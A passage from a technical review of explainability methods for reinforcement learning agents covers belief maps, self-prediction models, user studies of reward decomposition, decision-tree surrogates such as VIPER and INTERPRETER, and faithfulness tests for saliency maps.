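Subtracting the map of a rival action from the map of the chosen one shows which future states distinguish them. In a taxi game, this revealed two routes to the goal, one starting east and the other south. Yau and colleagues describe the routes as equally good and present them as a real case of value ambiguity, but the agent learned different values for them, 7.71 and 7.08.

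The main practical limit is the size of the belief maps. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so its table holds 3,000 action values, but a full set of belief maps needs 9 million entries. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping visits to a small set of human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) argues that nobody has shown that splitting values by future state works in complex environments, so it splits them by time instead. The office robot's return of 1.81 in the first section would split into 1 for the first step, 0 for the second and 0.81 for the third. This split has just one part per step, but it shows only when the agent expects a reward, not where the reward comes from.

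### Choosing through named predictions

A belief map sits beside the action values and plays no part in the choice. Lin and colleagues instead make the agent choose through its predictions about the future. The designers name some features of the future that people would understand, such as how much fuel a lander will burn or whether it will land safely. One network predicts the discounted total of each feature under the agent's own greedy policy, and a second network C combines these predictions into an action value:

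Q(s,a) = C(F₁(s,a), F₂(s,a), …)

Lin and colleagues call this an embedded self-prediction model. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward types and C adds them up.

Training updates the two networks separately. The error in the action value changes only C, while the prediction network learns only to predict the named features. If the action-value error also changed the prediction network, the agent could learn to use an output labelled "fuel" for something else. The predictions and the greedy policy still depend on each other. For a tabular version, Lin and colleagues prove that training converges if the features are informative enough and the algorithm refreshes its learning targets rarely enough.

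When C is linear, a feature's share of the gap is its weight times the difference between its two predictions. For other forms of C, Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients, with the rival action's predictions as the baseline. This is a natural baseline because the rival action has real predictions, so nobody has to invent a state with features missing. One can then look for a minimal sufficient explanation among the shares.

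The restriction did not seem to hurt performance. In Lunar Lander and a pole-balancing task, the agents performed about as well as ordinary DQNs. In a strategy game built on StarCraft 2, an agent with 17 named features won almost every game against its training opponent. A network with the same 17-number bottleneck but no named features failed to learn.

Some of the explanations revealed mistakes. In the pole-balancing task, an agent near the right-hand edge of the track pushed the cart left, mainly because of the cart's position. When Lin and colleagues tested the mirror image of that state, near the left-hand edge, the agent pushed left again, towards the edge. The explanation showed that the pole's angle had outweighed the danger. They suggest the agent had rarely been in that situation during training.

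In the strategy game, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent lost its base in the lower half of the map although it had enough money to defend it. Its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack. The explanation showed that the agent correctly predicted that more buildings would save the base, but gave more weight to the damage it expected to do in the upper half. This diagnosis is much more specific than a saliency map of the battlefield could provide.

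These explanations are faithful to one stage of the computation, because the named predictions fully determine the choice. They don't show how the first network turns inputs into predictions, which is as hard to trace as in any other network. Lin and colleagues did not test whether people find the explanations useful.

### Whether people benefit

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people, mostly students, none of whom had studied computer science or taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six reward types, such as damage to enemy forts and to friendly ones. One group saw a bar for each reward type, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.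 Each saliency map explained a single bar, as in the two-way split for the warehouse robot.

Participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

| Comparison of description scores | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and maps against neither | Higher | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars against everyone without | Higher | 0.012 |
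| Everyone with maps against everyone without | Somewhat higher | 0.086 |

The bars also helped people notice a fault in the agent's values, which included large penalties for damage to friendly forts even when the agent attacked enemies. Anderson and colleagues had trained the agent with SARSA, so its values still accounted for random attacks on friends that it no longer made. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all of them had seen the bars.

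The scores probably overstate the benefit somewhat. A quarter of the marks were for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, which the bars make almost obvious, and 36 of the 46 people who said it had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues also assigned explanations by session rather than by participant, but their statistical tests treat the participants as independent.

The predictions were less encouraging, as accuracy varied greatly between decision points and did not improve with practice. At one point, where the agent attacked a fort instead of a tank that threatened its friends, 77 per cent of participants guessed wrong. Of the 19 who guessed right, 68 per cent had seen the bars. But at three other points, the group with both bars and maps did worst and the control group did best. Seeing both explanations added more time than the two added separately, and the group that saw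 both accounted for 63 per cent of the cases where someone ran out of time.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran two online studies, one on a driving game with 127 participants and one on Pac-Man with 159. Participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane. Some saw reward bars for a few states, and others saw short videos. The states were chosen either at random or because the choice of action made a big difference to the expected return.

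People who saw the bars did significantly better in both games, with p-values below 0.02 for driving and below 0.001 for Pac-Man. Choosing important states helped only in Pac-Man, and only for people who saw videos. Adding this selection to the bars made no significant difference overall.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars unusually well. For Pac-Man, they also determined the right answers partly from the agents' action values, which the bars display. Because many of the game's actions are redundant, they showed bars only for the chosen action. Those bars explain the action's value but not why the agent preferred it to the others.

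Their agents also used HRA, whose parts Juozapaitis and colleagues found to be unreliable forecasts. Participants may have correctly identified what drove the agents' choices while misjudging the rewards the agents would later collect. The studies did not test for this.

People answered better with the bars than with the videos, but they were no more confident or satisfied. Asking users whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor way to tell whether they understand the agent.

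## Readable substitutes for a neural value function

The methods covered so far keep the network as the policy and describe what it does. Another option is to read a surrogate instead, usually a small decision tree or linear model trained to choose the same actions.

Some engineers keep the network running and use the surrogate only to learn how the network behaves. Every state where the two choose different actions is then an error in the explanation. Others switch the network off and let the surrogate control the robot. The surrogate is then the policy, so it can't misdescribe the agent and is judged by whether it earns enough reward.

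For example, at a charge of 0.9 and a distance of 0.7, the small tree from earlier recharges, but the linear warehouse robot delivers because delivering has an action value 0.2 higher than recharging. A supervisor who used the tree to explain the robot would wrongly expect it to recharge. If the tree controlled the robot, the robot would recharge, and its return would be about 0.2 lower.

### How VIPER extracts a tree

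Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which turns a network into a decision tree as follows.

1. Run the network for some episodes and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
3. Give each state a weight equal to the gap between its best and worst action values, V(s) − min Q(s,a).
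4. Draw a training set from the recorded states, picking heavier states more often, and fit a tree to it.
5. Run the tree for some episodes, add the states it visits to the collection with the network's choices as labels, and return to step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

Step 5 comes from an older algorithm, DAGGER. A tree's mistakes can lead it into states the network would never have reached, such as a car drifting towards the kerb. A tree trained only on the network's own driving would have no examples of how to recover.

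The weights in step 3 are VIPER's main addition. Bastani and colleagues prove that the return a tree loses, compared with the network, equals the expected sum of

Q(s, network's action) − Q(s, tree's action)

over the states that the tree visits. Here Q is the true value of taking an action and then following the network's policy. Each term is a value gap, and it is zero whenever the two agree. Suppose one tree disagrees with the network in 20 of 100 steps, each time with a gap of 0.01, and another disagrees once, with a gap of 5. The first loses 0.2 and the second loses 5, although the second agrees with the network 99 per cent of the time.

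Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme case with two surrogates. The first disagrees with the network in a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, yet it earns nothing. The second disagrees in a constant share of steps but earns less than one point below the network. A method that only counted disagreements would pick the first.

With two actions, the weight is the size of the value gap. The linear warehouse robot's gap is 0.6 at a charge of 0.9 and 0.04 at a charge of 0.76, so the first state gets 15 times the weight of the second. Reward shaping doesn't affect the value gap or the weights.

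With more than two actions, the weight can overstate the loss from a tree's mistake, because it measures the loss from the worst possible one. If a state's action values are 10, 9.9 and −50, its weight is 60, but a tree that picks the second-best action loses only 0.1. A state with values of 10, 5 and 5 has a weight of 5, and any mistake there loses 5.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and played perfectly in Atari Pong, in a simpler version of Pong, and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They were about a tenth the size of DAGGER's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

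Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, question whether the weights themselves help. On the original Atari Pong, weighted and unweighted trees of the same size performed about equally well. They suggest that this may be because their network's values were poorly estimated, their trees use a richer kind of test, or they limited the number of leaves rather than the depth. The first reason seems plausible, since their Atari networks learned a policy directly and had no action values, so the weights came from the logarithms of the action probabilities.

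Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because computers can check them. In their simpler Pong, the state is five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the paddle's position. Both the tree and the ball's motion follow linear rules within regions of the state space, so a solver can check all the starting states at once. It tests whether a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the tree never loses. The solver found a starting state from which the tree missed the ball, and a slightly longer paddle fixed the problem.

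A person may not be able to understand a tree even if a solver can check it. Anyone can follow a single path through a 1,000-node tree, but Kohler and colleagues argue that people can't work through a tree that large well enough to explain its choices.

### Imitating values or advantages

A tree could imitate the network's action values instead of its choices. It would then also estimate the return and show which decisions were close. But like the trees that learn action values directly, it would need splits that don't affect the choice, such as splits on parcel value in the warehouse example. A tree fitted to the gap between the robot's two action values would not need to split on parcel value.

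Dispoto and colleagues use the advantage function (for a greedy network, zero for the chosen action and the negative of the value gap for any other) in a method that they call EXPLAIN. The surrogate is a softmax regression, which applies a softmax to one weighted sum of the features per action. Their theory gives a lower bound on its return:

J(surrogate) − J(network) ≥ A − γD² / (2(1 − γ)³)

J is the expected return, and A is the expected advantage of the surrogate's actions in the states the network visits. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The formula assumes that no action value exceeds 1/(1 − γ).

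The guarantee is too weak to be useful in most cases. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, but the factor in front of D² is 495,000, so a D of 0.01 subtracts about 50 from the bound. If both policies are greedy and disagree in even one state, D is at least 1, and the bound allows a loss thousands of times larger than any possible return. The formula is more useful as a reason to train on both terms, as the algorithm does by raising the expected advantage while penalising the squared differences in probability.

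EXPLAIN needs only a fixed set of recorded episodes with their action values, whereas VIPER has to keep querying the network on new states. But these recordings contain no examples of recovering from the surrogate's mistakes.

Dispoto and colleagues tested the advantage term on a DQN that balanced a pole with 100 possible actions, several of which pushed equally hard. Imitation alone came close to the DQN's return, and adding the advantage term raised the average return and made returns less variable. This makes sense because plain imitation penalises a surrogate for choosing a different action with the same effect, but the advantage term does not. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to leave a valley, small errors matter less and imitation alone was enough.

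The third test used a trading agent built from boosted decision trees rather than a neural network. An importance measure gave substantial weight to most of the original agent's features. The surrogate's weights showed a simple rule: buy when the volume of the best bids exceeds the volume of the best offers, and sell short when it is lower. This rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs. It is easy to understand, but it may leave out whatever the original agent did with its other features.

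### Surrogates that use Shapley values

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) uses Shapley values to help choose training states. Li, Siddique and Cao designed the earlier SILVER method for agents with two actions and a few named inputs. Qian and Zhao extend it to Atari games, using a network layer that compresses each screen into 16 numbers.

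The method calculates each state's Shapley values and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it picks the state whose Shapley values are closest to halfway between the two cluster centres. It labels that state with the action the network selects, which is the "RL-guided" step, and fits a tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the results.

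This produces very little training data. Nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man give 36 pairs of clusters and so 36 states, and 18 actions in RoadRunner give 153. A logistic regression with a constant and 16 weights for each of RoadRunner's actions would have 306 numbers to fit. The clusters also may not correspond to actions, so a state halfway between two clusters may not be one where the network's choice between actions is close.

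*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops this selection step. It fits the surrogate to all the states the network visits in the recorded episodes and uses Shapley values only to describe which features matter. The table gives the surrogates' returns as percentages of the original DQN's return.

| Game | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
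| RoadRunner | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| LunarLander | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

The linear regression predicts the action's numeric code and rounds it, which causes the same problem as applying SHAP to these codes. In LunarLander, when the evidence is split between the left engine (1) and the right engine (3), the prediction can round to 2, the code for the main engine.

The readability of the other surrogates depends mostly on their inputs. LunarLander has eight physical inputs, such as height, speed and angle, and four actions, so a logistic regression has 36 numbers. Subtracting one action's formula from another's shows exactly how much each input contributes to the preference between those two actions, as it does in a linear model of action values.

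The formulas for the Atari games are not readable in any useful sense. For the DQN that plays Ms. Pac-Man, even the linear regression has a constant and 14 weights, and its inputs are unnamed outputs of a neural network. A player who learns that feature 12 has a weight of 1.88 learns nothing about ghosts or pellets. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also used a language model to explain the surrogates in words, but it explained one move by stating that feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 fell below theirs.

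The published diagrams show only the top three levels of the trees, but the scores come from the full trees. A reader of the diagram therefore sees a different policy from the one that produced the return.

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to use a tree to find the action for each of four Ms. Pac-Man states. The study seems to have used Qian and Zhao's earlier tree rather than the ReShap tree, because the questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12. Those are the features the earlier tree tests, while the ReShap tree begins by comparing feature 13 with 0.81. Whichever tree it used, the study measured whether people could follow a diagram, which is much easier than understanding how the agent plays.

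### High fidelity does not guarantee high return

Fidelity is how often a surrogate picks the same action as the network. If disagreements are independent, a surrogate with 95 per cent fidelity has only about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of matching the network for 100 steps in a row. It would need a fidelity of about 99.3 per cent to have an even chance.

Treating disagreements as independent is a simplification. They may cluster in a few difficult situations, and one disagreement can lead to a state where more are likely. Fidelity can therefore be higher when measured in the states the network visits than in the states the surrogate reaches.

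Many disagreements between a surrogate and the network are harmless, however. Schaul and colleagues found that one training update changed DoubleDQN's greedy action in about 9 per cent of states. A surrogate with 91 per cent fidelity therefore matches the network about as well as the network matches itself one update earlier. Neither figure measures how much the differences affect reward.

The tests by Qian and their colleagues include surrogates whose fidelity and return point in opposite directions.

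| Surrogate | Fidelity | Return compared with the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| ReShap tree for a DQN, LunarLander | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| ReShap logistic regression for a DQN, LunarLander | 73.0% | 198.4% |
| SILVER tree for a DQN, RoadRunner | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| SILVER logistic regression for a PPO agent, Ms. Pac-Man | 82.9% | Noticeably lower |

Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is right if the surrogate will replace the network, but if it is meant to explain the network, a high return doesn't make up for low fidelity. The RoadRunner tree chooses a different action from its DQN in almost half of all states, so it describes the DQN poorly even though it plays decently. The LunarLander regression earned almost twice the original return, which is further evidence that it behaved differently from the network.

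Fidelity can also be high for trivial reasons. In the ReShap study, one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained with A2C, took the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf matches it perfectly.

For explaining one decision, a surrogate's agreement with the network in that state matters more than its average agreement. But the two may agree for different reasons. The two warehouse robots whose formulas differ in their use of the energy meter make identical choices throughout the training data. Either one would therefore be a surrogate for the other with 100 per cent fidelity on that data, but would be wrong about which readings the other uses.

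### Programs that people can edit

Kohler and colleagues focus on replacing the network. Their method, INTERPRETER, collects data much as VIPER does, fits a tree with a limited number of leaves, and converts the tree into a short Python program of if-else statements. INTERPRETER ignores inputs that never change, such as the position of a ladder.

INTERPRETER's trees can also test the difference between two inputs. In Pong, for example, one test can check whether the ball is above the paddle, while an ordinary tree would need a series of separate tests on the two heights. Without these difference tests, no tree came close to the networks' scores on the Atari games, even with many nodes.

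With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original networks in six of eight Atari games. They did worse than the network in Tennis and failed to control two simulated walking robots. All the Atari networks were trained with PPO. The study used DQNs only in simpler control tasks, where some had not finished learning and the extracted trees performed poorly, so it provides little evidence about good value-based agents.

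When a program is readable, people can find and fix specific faults in it. In Pong, the opponent's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's, and one program used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. Kohler and colleagues replaced it with the ball's height. The program then played as well as before in the normal game, and its performance no longer dropped in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

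Seaquest's manual tells players to rescue divers, but the agent's rewards come from shooting enemies. The program therefore rarely brought divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver on board. It then saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent.

These edits work because the program controls the agent. If the tree only explained a network, editing it would not change the network's behaviour, and engineers would have to retrain the network to correct the fault.

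Nineteen machine learning practitioners rated Pong policies from INTERPRETER and three other methods. The participants judged how easily they could identify the important inputs, see how the policy used them, and check whether it chose actions for the right reasons. INTERPRETER got the highest rating on all three questions. The study covered one simple game and collected opinions rather than testing what participants understood. The ratings are weak evidence of understanding, because in Septon and colleagues' studies of reward bars, people who understood an agent better were no more satisfied with the explanation.

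Kohler and colleagues also measured how quickly each policy chooses an action, reasoning that a policy is easier for a person to follow if it needs less computation. Their Python programs took 79 microseconds on average, while trees of the same size in a standard software library took 236 and the neural networks took 466. Speed doesn't seem to be a good measure of readability, since running a tree faster doesn't make it easier to read.

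Another of their examples shows that a program can reproduce a policy exactly without explaining it clearly. They imitated a human expert's rule for fertilising maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program reproduced every action, but its tests use quantities such as nitrogen minus days since planting, or nitrogen minus biomass. The original rule is shorter and much easier to understand.

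### A network designed to be readable

Instead of imitating a finished network, researchers can build one whose internal steps are easier to inspect. An early example is i-DQN, the DQN variant with learned reference points by Annasamy and Sycara. It has 20 reference points for each action, each tied to a fixed return v between −25 and 25. If h is the hidden representation of the current screen and k_i is a reference point, the network calculates

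w_i = exp(h · k_i) / Σ exp(h · k_j)

Q(s,a) = Σ w_i v_i

The weights w_i add up to 1, so the action value is a weighted average of the fixed returns. If the network gives a weight of 0.8 to a return of 25 and 0.2 to a return of 5, the action value is 21. People can see which reference points produced this number, but ordinary hidden layers still compute h, so this step doesn't show which objects on the screen mattered.

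Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the network had memorised positions and learned only shallow features, so they tested it on altered game screens. In Ms. Pac-Man, they placed an extra pellet next to a route the agent had followed during training. The agent ignored the pellet and repeated its old moves, with high confidence at first. In Space Invaders, they flipped a triangular formation of enemy ships, and the agent kept firing from the left as before, although this no longer worked.

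A few handmade examples aren't enough to measure how often the agent overfits, but they support the idea that it had learned particular routes rather than general rules about pellets or enemies. The reference points helped identify what to test.

Weighting image reconstruction ten times more heavily when training i-DQN made its decoded images clearer but reduced its Ms. Pac-Man score by about 45 per cent. With the original weighting, i-DQN averaged 6,132 points in training after ten million frames, compared with 2,251 for a DoubleDQN. But i-DQN also used a different exploration method, so the higher score doesn't show that the readable design helped.

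### Should the model be readable from the start?

The best argument for readable models is that they need no separate explanation. If a small tree performs as well as the network, engineers can use the tree instead. If it performs much worse, it must differ from the network in some decisions that matter, so it is also a doubtful explanation of the network. A surrogate that runs alongside the network is therefore most useful when it has high fidelity but makes a few errors too serious for it to replace the network.

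Extracting a tree from a network isn't always the best way to get a good tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the extracted tree will perform poorly if a tree can't approximate the expert well. A method that trained the tree directly could look for a different policy that might suit a small tree better. But the same paper notes that existing direct methods couldn't use neural networks during training, and Bastani and colleagues found that an earlier direct method failed even at balancing a pole.

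Bastani and colleagues use the network as a training aid. They cite earlier work suggesting that networks often outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because the task requires such a complicated function. If so, engineers can train a network, extract a decision tree from it, test the tree and discard the network, leaving a policy that people can read.

This approach is harder to apply to images. A test on a single pixel means very little, and a tree with enough pixel tests to recognise a ghost would be unreadable. VIPER's Pong tree and the INTERPRETER programs avoid the problem by using lists of object positions, which INTERPRETER gets from the game's memory but which a camera does not provide.

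The list of objects can also leave out something important. Kohler and colleagues mention the oxygen gauge in Seaquest and the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man, which an object detector may treat as background. A policy that receives only the listed objects can't respond to anything else, however well people understand its rules. Bastani and colleagues consider named inputs a reasonable requirement for safety-critical systems, because checking such a system usually requires a model of how those inputs change.

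In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) turned expert networks into various types of small programs and compared them using automatic measures of how easily a person could work out the policy's actions. They found that no type offered the best balance of readability and performance across tasks.

If an agent's inputs already have clear meanings, as the warehouse robot's do, it seems sensible to try a readable model first and use a network only if the readable model loses too much return. For an agent whose input is camera images, engineers could train a neural network to detect objects and let a readable program choose the action. The detector would still be hard to interpret, but people could compare its list of objects with the image, which is easier than checking why a DQN valued one action slightly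 above another.

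## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

"The robot delivered because its battery was well charged" implies that the robot would have done something else with a lower charge. Anyone with access to the robot can check this by lowering the battery reading and watching what it does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build a definition of faithfulness on checks of this kind. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

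- **Agreement:** its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions, to within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs that those interventions produce.

The definition was written for language models, but nothing in it is specific to language. Under it, faithfulness depends on the interventions, so the same scores can be faithful for small changes and unfaithful for large ones. For example, the gradient of the warehouse robot's small network correctly predicts the effect of lowering the charge from 0.9 to 0.85, but not from 0.9 to 0.8.

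Testers often "remove" an input by setting it to zero or filling it with noise, but this can make the test invalid. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model's response to such an input may only show how it extrapolates. Their remedy is to hide random parts of the input throughout training, so that the model learns to handle missing parts. An ordinary DQN isn't trained this way, so a half-blank screen is unlike the screens it was trained on.

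### Flip tests and keep tests

For a greedy policy, the most relevant effect to predict is a change of action. A flip test sets the features with high scores to reference values and checks whether the agent switches to another action. A keep test sets all the other features to their reference values instead and checks whether the agent still takes the same action.

The linear warehouse robot delivers when its charge is 0.9, the distance is 0.5 and the parcel value is 1. An attribution of Q(deliver) assigns 2.0 to the parcel, 1.5 to the battery and 0.6 to the distance, relative to a reference charge of 0.6, a distance of 0.7 and a parcel value of 0.

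| Feature | Predicted fall in Q(deliver) if it changes | Actual fall | Action if only this feature changes | Action if only this feature is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel value | 2.0 | 2.0 | Deliver | Recharge |
| Battery | 1.5 | 1.5 | Recharge | Deliver |
| Distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | Deliver | Recharge |

The scores perfectly pass a test of how well they explain values, but they fail both tests of how well they explain the choice. The parcel has the highest score, yet changing it doesn't flip the action, and keeping it alone doesn't preserve the action. An attribution of the value gap gives 1.2 to the battery, 0.4 to the distance and 0 to the parcel. Its top feature, the battery, passes both tests.

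The two tests can disagree when features work together. With the self-driving car's two obstacle sensors, changing one never flips the action, but keeping either one preserves it. The opposite happens with the office robot whose gap is bd − 0.25. When it has a full battery and plenty of dirt, emptying the battery or removing the dirt sends it to the dock, but neither feature alone is enough to make it clean. Running both tests on single features and on groups shows whether one feature is enough or several are needed together.

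The flip test is too easy to pass when the action values are nearly tied. At a charge of 0.76, the linear robot's action values differ by only 0.04, so a small change to the battery or the distance can flip the action. A tester should therefore also change features with low scores by comparable amounts, and report the difference in action values alongside the action.

Two popular kinds of evidence do not test these predictions. SARFA's agreement with chess experts shows that its maps match human judgement, and high fidelity shows that a surrogate picks the same actions as the network, perhaps for different reasons.

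### Randomising the network's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, start from a weaker requirement, that a map explaining what a network has learned must change when the network's learned weights change. Their parameter-randomisation test replaces the weights with random ones, redraws the map for the same input, and compares the two maps. They randomise the layers cumulatively until the whole network is random, and also one at a time with the rest left intact.

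A gradient map of a linear model automatically passes a test of whether the map depends on the model's parameters, since the gradient consists of the weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names two methods for neural networks, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps turned out not to depend on the network's parameters or its training data.

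A companion test compares maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which can't have learned anything general about the images. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods still produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for the shuffled-label network, although it classified no better than chance. Perhaps these maps mostly traced the digit's outline, which doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed both tests.

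The test provides strong evidence against methods that fail it but little evidence for methods that pass. The warehouse robot's scores for Q(deliver) pass because they depend entirely on its weights, yet they still rank the parcel first.

Huber and colleagues applied the randomisation test to agents. They trained one DQN on each of four Atari games: Breakout and Space Invaders, which DQNs play well, and Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, which they play badly. They then compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 states from each game. Two of these were SARFA and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. The other three came from image classification:

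- **Occlusion sensitivity** slides a square of a single colour over the screen and records how far the value of the chosen action falls.
- **RISE** covers the screen with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the chosen action's value when that pixel is visible.
- **LIME** divides the screen into irregular patches, blanks out different combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the agent's responses.

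Most of the maps changed a great deal as Huber and colleagues randomised the layers, starting with the output layer, but randomising the output layer had little effect on the blurring maps. This is a serious fault because the output layer turns the same hidden activity into a different value for each action.

To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the blurring method at a time. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made hardly any difference. Scoring each patch by the change in the chosen action's value, instead of by the changes in all the outputs, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer. The problem was therefore the use of all the outputs, as one would expect, since that formula can give the warehouse robot's parcel a higher score than its battery.

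LIME's maps also looked suspiciously stable on one of the three similarity measures, which compares the edges in two maps. Huber and colleagues think this is an artefact, because LIME uses the same patches for a given screen whatever the network's weights are, so the edges between patches stay in the same places.

### Uncovering the screen piece by piece

A deletion test removes the inputs from the highest score to the lowest and measures how quickly the output falls. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and restores the inputs in the same order. Its result is the area under the output curve, which should be larger if the scores are faithful because the output rises early. Huber and colleagues used only insertion because they felt deletion was too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

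The result depends on which output the tester measures. For the warehouse robot, the tester starts with the features at their reference values, where Q(deliver) is 4.9 and the gap is −1.0, and restores one feature at a time.

| Order of restoring features | Q(deliver) after each step | Gap after each step |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel, battery, distance | 6.9, 8.4, 9.0 | −1.0, 0.2, 0.6 |
| Battery, distance, parcel | 6.4, 7.0, 9.0 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 |

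The order that begins with the parcel scores higher when the test measures Q(deliver), averaging 8.1 against 7.5. If the test measures the gap instead, the order that begins with the battery scores higher, averaging 0.47 against −0.07. The robot also starts delivering one step earlier in that order.

Huber and colleagues measured the action value to test how well a map captures the agent's estimate of the state, and the action's advantage to test how well it captures the agent's preference for that action. At each step they uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2 per cent of the frame, and recorded both outputs for the action that the agent chose on the full screen. They hid pixels with black in some tests and random values in others, because earlier work had found that insertion and deletion tests are sensitive to how pixels are hidden. The table gives the results for Ms. Pac-Man, and higher scores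 are better.

| Method | Action value, black | Advantage, black | Action value, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Blurring | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Map of random scores | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

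With pixels hidden in black, occlusion sensitivity did best on the action value and SARFA did best on the advantage. The same methods did best in Frostbite. SARFA also led on the advantage in Space Invaders, but a version of LIME beat it in Breakout. This is the best evidence so far that the choice of target matters for real DQNs, because SARFA, which is designed to explain one particular action, did best on the measure most closely tied to which action the agent picks.

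The ranking no longer held when Huber and colleagues replaced the hidden pixels with random values. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, maps of random scores then beat all five methods on the advantage. SARFA recovered in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite when it made its maps with blurring instead of black patches, but its results then dropped to about the level of random maps when the test used black pixels. Tuning did not fix this, although Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to find maps that did well on all the measures.

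Each map may show how the agent responds to one particular kind of damage to the screen. More worryingly, the test itself may be invalid. An insertion test begins with screens the agent never saw in training, and the networks sometimes gave these screens large negative values, so part of each curve reflects extrapolation. Results also varied widely from state to state, and there was only one agent per game. These results are good grounds for rejecting a map that does not beat random scores under any condition, but they are a weak basis for choosing between two maps that both do.

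A more direct test would be to count how many pixels a tester has to uncover before the agent returns to its original action and stays with it. Huber and colleagues did not report this count. It would avoid choosing between the action value and the advantage, but the agent would still see unfamiliar screens.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

One way to get valid inputs is to change the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen. Atrey and colleagues did this after reviewing how other researchers had used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims in total.

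All 46 claims equated bright areas with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. One relied on more maps from repeated runs of the game, and the other two on altered inputs, such as the extra pellet that Annasamy and Sycara placed next to Pac-Man's route. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would disprove this.

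Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim name the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. A tester can then change the game while keeping the relevant idea intact, and check whether the saliency map and the behaviour still match the claim. They warn against interventions that also change something else important. For example, moving the player changes its distance from every enemy.

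Atrey and colleagues used rebuilt versions of two Atari games that let them set every object's position. In Breakout, players like to open a tunnel through the bricks so the ball can bounce behind the wall. Saliency maps often light up around the tunnel, so people have come to believe that agents aim at it. To test this, the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, tunnel included. If the agent had learned to look for tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the bricks did not restore the original pattern.

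The experiment contradicts the claim that the agent recognises tunnels and aims at them wherever they are, but the agent may still have learned something about a tunnel in the usual place.

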